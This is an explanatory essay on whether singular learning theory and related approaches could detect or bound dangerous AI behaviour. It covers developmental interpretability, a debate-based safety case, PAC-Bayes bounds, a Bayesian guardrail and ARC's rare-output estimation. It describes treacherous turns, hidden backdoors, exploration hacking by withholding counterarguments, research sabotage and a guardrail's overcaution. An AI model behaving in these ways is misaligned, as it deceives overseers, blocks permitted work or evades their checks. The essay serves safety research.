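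Two arguments together come close to this claim, though nobody in the field has quite made it. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* starts from physics. It argues that phase transitions are easy to find and worth finding, because at many of them measurable quantities diverge and large-scale order appears. The field's founders also expected transitions to be similar across networks, much as every mouse is different but has the same organs in the same arrangement. They therefore hoped to stop a training run as a tendency to deceive began to form.

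In *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability*, an interview from the programme's first year, Hoogland gave two reasons to watch a network during training instead of waiting until the end. A dangerous capability might become "stuck and crystallized" once a network has acquired it. Hoogland also thought that watching structure form was the only way to build an exhaustive picture of what a network contains.

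Wentworth's argument about extrapolation, which he called hand-wavy, covers the periods between transitions, when a network changes slowly enough to give observers plenty of warning. Combined with the argument that the detector catches sudden changes, it seems to cover every danger.

The founders of developmental interpretability wrote that they did not believe all of a network's knowledge and computation emerges in transitions. Their working hypothesis was only that enough of it does to organise the study of networks. That is a sensible standard for science. Explaining 99% of a network's structure would be an enormous advance, but the backdoor could still be in the other 1%.

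Wentworth's reassurance about slow change depends on observers watching something that reflects the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that in modular addition, researchers can track the components of the circuit before accuracy on new data jumps. The structure is already growing while the test results look flat, so anyone who extrapolated from those results would have predicted that accuracy would stay flat.

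The right internal measurement would have given a warning, but researchers knew to look for waves of particular frequencies only because they had already analysed a finished network. A slowly growing structure for deception would be harder to detect, since there is no finished example to derive the measurement from. If it grew without affecting behaviour during training, both the observer and the detector would miss it.

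In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found evidence that small transitions are common and that the overall loss conceals them. If a model learns many skills suddenly but at different times, its overall loss can still fall smoothly. To separate the transitions, they identified the directions in weight space along which the loss has the highest curvature. They then calculated how much the weights' movement along each direction changed the loss on each example, and grouped the examples whose losses changed at similar times.

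They tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer was involved, but not whether the sum required carrying a one. Examples with a carry made up 51% of the best group from ordinary loss curves and 97% of the best group from the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups showed a breakthrough after the overall loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups for grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after an opening clause.

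This supports a conjecture by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that sudden changes are everywhere, but it counts against relying on any single curve to reveal them. The local learning coefficient of a whole network is also a single curve. If λ is 5,000, a structure that changes it by 2 has an effect of 0.04%. In Watanabe's linear networks, the average estimates were off by up to about 3%. Comparing checkpoints would cancel a steady bias but not random error, which would have to be tiny for a 0.04% change to stand out. Measuring one component at a time helps if the structure is concentrated in a few components.

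Kangaslahti and colleagues' method has a different blind spot. It finds skills that many examples share and discards examples that fit no group. It would probably discard examples of a response to one rare trigger, and it could not group examples of a trigger that is absent from the data. They have tried the method only on small models, because it needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations.

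Researchers can also detect a transition without recognising why it matters for safety. The agent in the coin game presumably learned to move through the level at some point in training. A researcher who saw that transition would have recorded a useful new ability, and its timing and size would not have shown that the agent had the wrong goal.

Hoogland's magnet analogy raises the same difficulty. When a magnet cools past a critical temperature, it acquires a north pole and a south pole, and a minute disturbance decides which way they point. Both directions have the same energy, so measurements of temperature and energy during the transition would be the same either way. The interviewer asked whether a slight difference in the weights could similarly decide whether a model became deceptive, and Hoogland replied that this was speculative. If it could, and the honest and deceptive outcomes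 were as symmetrical as the magnet's two directions, they would have the same loss and the same λ.

A treacherous turn, in which a model cooperates until it is in a position to stop, may involve no transition when it happens, although *SLT for AI Safety* lists it among the ways a model might suddenly change. A deployed model can change its behaviour because its circumstances have changed, while its weights stay the same. The structure responsible would have formed earlier, perhaps long before, and researchers would have had to recognise it then. In AXRP's episode 38.2 (2024), Hoogland described detecting a planned treacherous turn as the kind of question to answer "someday", with a better-developed theory.

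**Missed measurements.** Even if every dangerous structure formed in a recognisable transition, somebody would have to measure the right component, on the right data, at the right time. A transition can begin and end between two saved checkpoints. The sampler can also fail, as it did in 7 of Shirodkar's 18 runs. Barez and colleagues warn that people may examine some circuits, find nothing wrong and conclude that the model is safe, while the dangerous behaviour comes from a part they didn't examine. They consider this false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research.

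An imperfect detector would still be worth having. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous structure, and the detector detects 90% of such structures and never raises a false alarm. If it flags nothing, the chance of a dangerous structure falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But this result depends on the 90% detection rate, which researchers can estimate only on structures they already know how to find. The rate could be far lower for a structure unlike any of those.

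## Can the theory contribute to a worst-case safety argument?

Singular learning theory could supply evidence for a worst-case safety argument, but its main proponents don't expect it to supply the whole argument. *SLT for AI Safety* says that progress in the theory "would not be enough to guarantee safety on its own" and would put more of a burden on other areas of safety research.

Resolution's founders want asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training protocol reaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for any type of learner powerful enough to plausibly reach AGI. Resolution plans to prove that a protocol is safe if training meets certain assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than proving a guarantee for neural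 networks. Singular learning theory would provide "the knobs" for adjusting training, but wouldn't show how to set them.

### A theorem about debate and the evidence it needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows what a combined argument could look like. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the paper's setting, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which its operators reset the data centre. The main danger the sketch analyses is sabotage, such as faked results.

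The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human or a model imitating one picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. If the rules make lying a losing strategy against a good opponent, debaters who play well will be honest. The safety case needs four claims:

| Claim | Intended support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play | Rewards have levelled off, and the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would win | Nobody has a reliable test for avoided strategies |
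| Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | A theorem about the rules of the debate | The theorem needs accurate judges, and answers that small errors don't overturn |
| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues during use | This fails if a single error could be disastrous |
| A low error rate is enough for safety | Sabotage would take many bad actions | This fails for the same reason |

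Learning theory bears mainly on the first claim. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater could withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues list six possible ways to rule this out, one of which uses susceptibilities. Researchers would look for extra training data that the weights are unusually sensitive to and that would greatly raise the reward. Finding such data would suggest that the model had been passing up reward.

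Susceptibilities are local measurements, so this test might miss a winning strategy behind a barrier of high loss, like the one that may have kept the toy network from moving from the pentagon to the hexagon. Researchers also have to choose which examples to measure, so they would have to think of the kind of debate in which the missing argument would win. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that the model had explored enough, though a positive one would still be useful.

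Even without exploration hacking, gradient descent might get stuck at a poor solution. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that it won't, but they suggest that learning theory might provide some. Their current evidence that training can find good strategies comes from a much simpler kind of game, which computers can solve efficiently and whose strategies fit in a table.

The argument therefore depends completely on the first claim, which remains empirical. If that claim is false, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply, so it sets no limit on the error rate. Both debaters could then be avoiding the same counterargument while their rewards level off and the judges approve false answers. Resolution's founders say debate is useless if its safe solutions exist but practical training can't reach them.

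The last two claims restrict where the argument can be used. Under a standard analysis of low-stakes settings, which assumes a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows in proportion to ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T is the total number of decisions. With k at 100 and T at a million, ρk√T is 100,000ρ. A company could accept a loss on that scale if ρ were a few minutes of wasted computing, but not if ρ were a catastrophe.

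The error rate also has to stay low within each run. An agent that did 99 assignments honestly and sabotaged the hundredth from start to finish would have an average error rate of only 1%.

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument to high-stakes settings by finding "bad contexts", in which a model would behave differently, and they mention singular learning theory as one possible way to find them. If it could, it would contribute directly to a worst-case argument. But a statistic calculated on data that never provoke the behaviour can miss it, as in the two-weight model, so the method would need some way to generate contexts that do provoke it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

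### Bounds that hold for almost every data set

Bayesian statistics can support more cautious claims than Watanabe's formula for expected error. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") hold for nearly every data set, not just on average.

Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Choose a prior φ over the weights before seeing the data, and let ρ be any other distribution over the weights, which may depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, every ρ satisfies

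average loss on new examples ≤ average loss on the training examples + √[(KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8) / (2n − 1)]

where both averages are also over weights drawn from ρ. KL(ρ‖φ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ has moved from the prior.

With a million examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats and δ at one in a thousand, the margin is 5.02 percentage points. Reducing δ to one in a million raises it only to 5.03. Stronger protection against an unlucky data set therefore barely widens the margin, but the bound doesn't protect against an unlucky input, because it still averages over inputs.

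The inequality holds no matter how ρ is chosen, so it doesn't require Bayesian learning. A researcher could take weights found by gradient descent and let ρ be the prior restricted to a region of similarly good weights around them. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the region's prior probability. By Watanabe's volume formula, the weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum have a prior probability of roughly n^(−λ), so the divergence is about λ log n. With a million examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a λ of about 360.

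The learning coefficient could therefore contribute to a guarantee about a network without anyone having to explain why gradient descent found that network. The guarantee would cover weights drawn from the region, which is close to covering the deployed network but not quite the same. It would also require a proven lower bound on the region's volume. The usual sampler only estimates the volume, and stopping it too early makes the region look larger, and the guarantee look stronger, than they are.

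*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* proves a bound that contains λ explicitly. It concerns a Gibbs posterior, which gives each setting a weight proportional to φ(w) · exp(−ωn × its training loss), where ω controls how strongly the data count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average excess loss is at most

2 / [(1 − ωL/2) ωn] · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

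where m is the multiplicity, L limits how noisy the loss is, and C does not depend on n.

This is close to the finite-sample statement that Watanabe's theory lacks, but the numbers are much worse. For squared error, with predictions no larger than 1 in absolute value and noise of variance 1, the paper's formula gives L = 36, and the best choice of ω makes the factor in front 144/n. With a λ of 5,000 and a billion examples, the bound is about 0.015 even if C is zero. In the same case, Watanabe's formula gives an expected error of about 0.00001 for the Bayesian averaged prediction. The two quantities are not identical, but the comparison indicates how much looser a bound a developer might have to accept to get a guarantee that holds at a stated sample size.

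The theorem makes the familiar assumptions that the examples are independent and that the variance of the excess loss shrinks along with its mean, much as in Watanabe's variance condition. For networks of rectified linear units, the paper also assumes that the network can reproduce the true function. It then shows that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that could do so, however large the trained network is. But the theorem describes a Gibbs posterior, so, as before, it does not directly cover networks trained by gradient descent.

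### Letting the most worrying hypothesis decide

A Bayesian can also be cautious about individual inputs. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that can veto an agent's actions. The guardrail keeps a posterior over hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It uses the highest probability given by any hypothesis that is still plausible, because averaging could hide a serious danger.

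Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9.8% and 0.2%, and the chance of harm under each is 0, 1% and 80% respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 0.3%, which a developer might accept. But if the third hypothesis still counts as plausible, the cautious estimate is 80%, and the guardrail blocks the action.

The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Bayesian updating never lowers the probability of the true hypothesis below δ times its prior. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest risk estimate among the kept hypotheses is at least as high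 as the true risk.

The bound holds at all times and in every context at once, including contexts that have never occurred, and it doesn't require independent data. It is therefore a worst-case claim over inputs, apart from the small probability δ that the bound fails. This shows that Bayesian statistics can support worst-case claims as well as average-case ones.

Its assumptions are demanding. The hypotheses must be countable, meaning they could be numbered one by one, and the truth must be among them with a positive prior probability. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on that probability. If each bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its prior probability, a 1,000-bit hypothesis has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guardrail would then have to account for a vast number of strange hypotheses, some of which would predict disaster from harmless actions.

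Bengio and colleagues found this kind of overcaution in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms whose rewards depended on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, 99% confidence requires α below about 0.00001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by blocking almost every action, so the agent earned very little. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the patterns.

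Several gaps remain between singular learning theory and a bound of this form. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so no single setting has the positive prior probability that the proof requires. For continuous models, Bengio and colleagues point to an older theorem about how the posterior concentrates, but neural networks violate its conditions. Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models that violate these conditions, so it is a natural place to look for a replacement theorem.

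One approach is to treat small regions of weight space as the hypotheses. The weight settings within 1/n of the best loss have a prior probability of roughly n^(−λ). With a λ of 5,000 and a billion examples, that is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the guardrail would have to keep almost every region. Larger regions would have a higher prior probability, but the settings within one of them could make different predictions about harm. Someone would also have to search for the most worrying region, but the local learning coefficient describes only the region that training reached.

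The cautious rule handles the two-weight model better than the coefficient does. The coefficient was the same whether the weight b, which the data left undetermined, was harmless or catastrophic. A guardrail that considered every b allowed by the prior would block the action because some of those values predict harm. It protects by accounting for uncertainty about b, without determining which value is correct.

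Practical problems remain even with a countable list of hypotheses. The system has to calculate the posterior and find the worst plausible hypothesis before the agent can act. A neural network would probably do this approximately, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.

### ARC's attempt to do better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has a more direct goal, which is to calculate how often a network will fail without waiting for it to fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a precisely defined bad output on a given distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random testing.

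ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who understood the network well enough to know that the conditions were independent could multiply the probabilities and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples in total, whereas estimating the probability of the combination directly would take about 10¹⁸.

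ARC wants algorithms that find and use much more complicated structure of this kind. It calls the structural account of a network a heuristic explanation. The explanation could be as large as the network and unreadable to people, as long as an algorithm could use it to estimate the network's behaviour. Developers would train the network to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe, while a second process searched for input distributions that raised it. Each estimate would still be an average over inputs, but the adversarial search over distributions would bring the method closer to the worst case.

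ARC's standard of evidence is also stricter. It wants "mechanistic" estimates, which never assume that a model's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", but the sampler for the local learning coefficient would not qualify because it estimates the loss from random batches.

The results so far are for much simpler problems than catastrophe. Wu and Hilton tested four methods for predicting how often transformers with one, two or four layers would output a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times. The methods that searched for inputs producing the token did best. Wu and Hilton still want alternatives, because a search can fail if the dangerous inputs are hard to find. One alternative splits the network's internal activity into two parts,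 treats them as independent and recombines them across samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, went further with an algorithm that runs no inputs through the network. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type in which every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer. The algorithm starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. On MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. It used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually include no instance of such a rare event.

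This is impressive, but the weights were random, and the algorithm's guarantee is an average over random weights. Wu and colleagues say that trained networks and real-world inputs remain key challenges. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out the same limits. It studies trained transformers by sampling their internal activity, which does not meet ARC's stricter standard.

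ARC's plan for trained networks overlaps with developmental interpretability. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, nobody could find a hidden failure by studying the finished network. ARC therefore proposes to watch training and record each structure as it enters the weights.

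The local learning coefficient and susceptibilities might help by showing when and where to look. But ARC needs a description that an estimator can use, and we can infer very little about what has formed from a change in a coefficient. ARC doesn't yet know how to write such a description either. According to the same overview of its work, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example.

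### Kosoy's worst case over distributions

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda concerns a different weakness of Bayesian learning: the truth may not be among the learner's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives this as the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, the agenda's theory of learning and decision-making. An agent is usually much smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't hold a complete and exact hypothesis about that world.

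An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent rates each action by its expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the agent believes that one action has between a 20% and 90% chance of success, and another has a 40% chance. A Bayesian who considered every value in that range equally likely would rate the first action at 55% and choose it. An infra-Bayesian would rate it at 20% and choose the second.

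The agent can also learn which set is correct. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, proves limits on how much an agent loses while it learns. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains the standard for a simple class of problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions. The agent has to get nearly the best result it could have guaranteed against the least favourable distribution in the true set. A hypothesis can be true without specifying every part of the world, as long as its set includes what actually happens.

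This addresses a serious problem for Watanabe's theory, whose free energy formula generally fails for singular models that can't represent the true distribution. Kosoy's approach expects hypotheses to be incomplete and still limits the agent's losses. But its worst case covers only the distributions in the true set, so the guarantee depends on that set. If the set is too broad, the agent may secure very little.

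Kosoy's theorems also concern idealised learners, so little follows from them about the networks that companies train. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes an alignment protocol that is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them, but calls it hypothesised. By contrast, researchers can measure singular learning theory's quantities in real networks. To combine the two approaches, someone would have to replace Watanabe's single true distribution with a set of distributions and prove how fast a singular model learns in the worst case over that set. The learning coefficient λ might still determine the rate, but it depends on the true distribution, so a worst-case result would need a bound on λ that holds for every distribution in the set.

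### Could the theory compare a network with a brain?

Some people have hoped that singular learning theory itself could provide a guarantee. A post on LessWrong argued that human brains and neural networks are both learning machines, and that brains are almost certainly singular too. A sufficiently developed theory might therefore prove a limit on how much the values learned by one can differ from those learned by the other. If one of the learners were a very ethical human, this would be an alignment guarantee. The post acknowledged that the theory would have to cover reinforcement learning and models that can't represent the truth, and that the guarantee would have to hold even after the AI began to reflect on its own values and influence its own training.

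Researchers have since extended the theory to reinforcement learning, but the extension offers no way to compare the values of two learners. The learning coefficient can't be used for this, because two networks can have the same coefficient and opposite goals. The coefficient also depends on how a learner is parameterised, and nobody knows the brain's parameters, loss or learning rule.

A claim about the maximum difference is also much stronger than Watanabe's formulas, which describe average error on the training distribution. A human and a language model learn from very different data, and the situations that matter most may be ones that neither has met. Even if the two provably agreed on average, they could still disagree in a rare case where the AI had a chance to seize power.

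The evidence behind the hope has weakened too. The post's author had given up on mathematical approaches to alignment until Vaintrob and a colleague found that the theory's predictions matched measurements of a network trained on modular addition. Vaintrob has since used modular addition, with a squared-error loss, as an example of a task where no singularity dominates the free energy. The measurements may still be accurate, but they no longer give much reason to expect Watanabe's theorems to extend from such networks to brains.
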